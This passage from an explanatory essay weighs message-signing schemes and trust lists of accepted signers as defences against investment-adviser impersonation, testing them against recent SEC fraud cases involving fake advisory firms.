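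A narrower rule would do less harm. A brokerage could publicly promise to sign all its messages, and an investor's device could then refuse unsigned messages that claim to come from that brokerage while still accepting them from other senders. Domain owners can already do something similar for email with DMARC. Signing would need to be nearly universal only within each firm that made the promise. The adviser who doesn't sign her messages would keep her clients' trust, but fraudsters would have a reason to impersonate her instead of the large brokerage.

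### Control of the trust lists

Someone has to decide whose signatures count. If a few technology companies decided this for every browser and phone, they could exclude a competitor, a foreign firm or a publication they disliked, and the excluded firm's clients would see only a warning. Removing an issuer by mistake would do as much harm, because every device that used the list of accepted issuers would stop recognizing its signatures.

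The objection is weaker in finance than elsewhere because regulators already decide who may sell investments, and firms can already contest those decisions. A list drawn from the official registers would give technology companies little new power, provided they had to accept the regulator's entries. It would give regulators somewhat more, since removing a firm would take effect on clients' screens within hours. Giving firms notice, keeping a public log of changes and allowing quick appeals would be sensible conditions.

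A list is still only as reliable as its test for admitting firms, and two recent cases show what it would and wouldn't stop. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC complaint alleging that two shell entities impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. A list that vetted applicants properly would not have given the impostors a key in either firm's name.

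In November 2026 the SEC sued eight entities over fake advisory firms and crypto platforms that allegedly took at least $37 million from more than 1,500 investors (Romero, *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme*, 2026). All eight were registered as companies in Colorado, and the SEC thinks people overseas probably ran them (Stone, *Fake Crypto Trading Platforms Took $37 Million Through Group Chats, SEC Says*, 2026). If the list of permitted signers had accepted any registered company, the eight entities could have signed every message in their own names.

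The entities allegedly worked in four pairs between August 2024 and May 2026, or about five and a half months a pair. Removing a firm after complaints arrived would often have been too late, because the operators were about to move on. A list could make new firms wait a year before their signatures counted. That wait would have outlasted each pair, unless the operators had registered the companies well in advance. But every honest new firm would also go its first year without a signature that counted.
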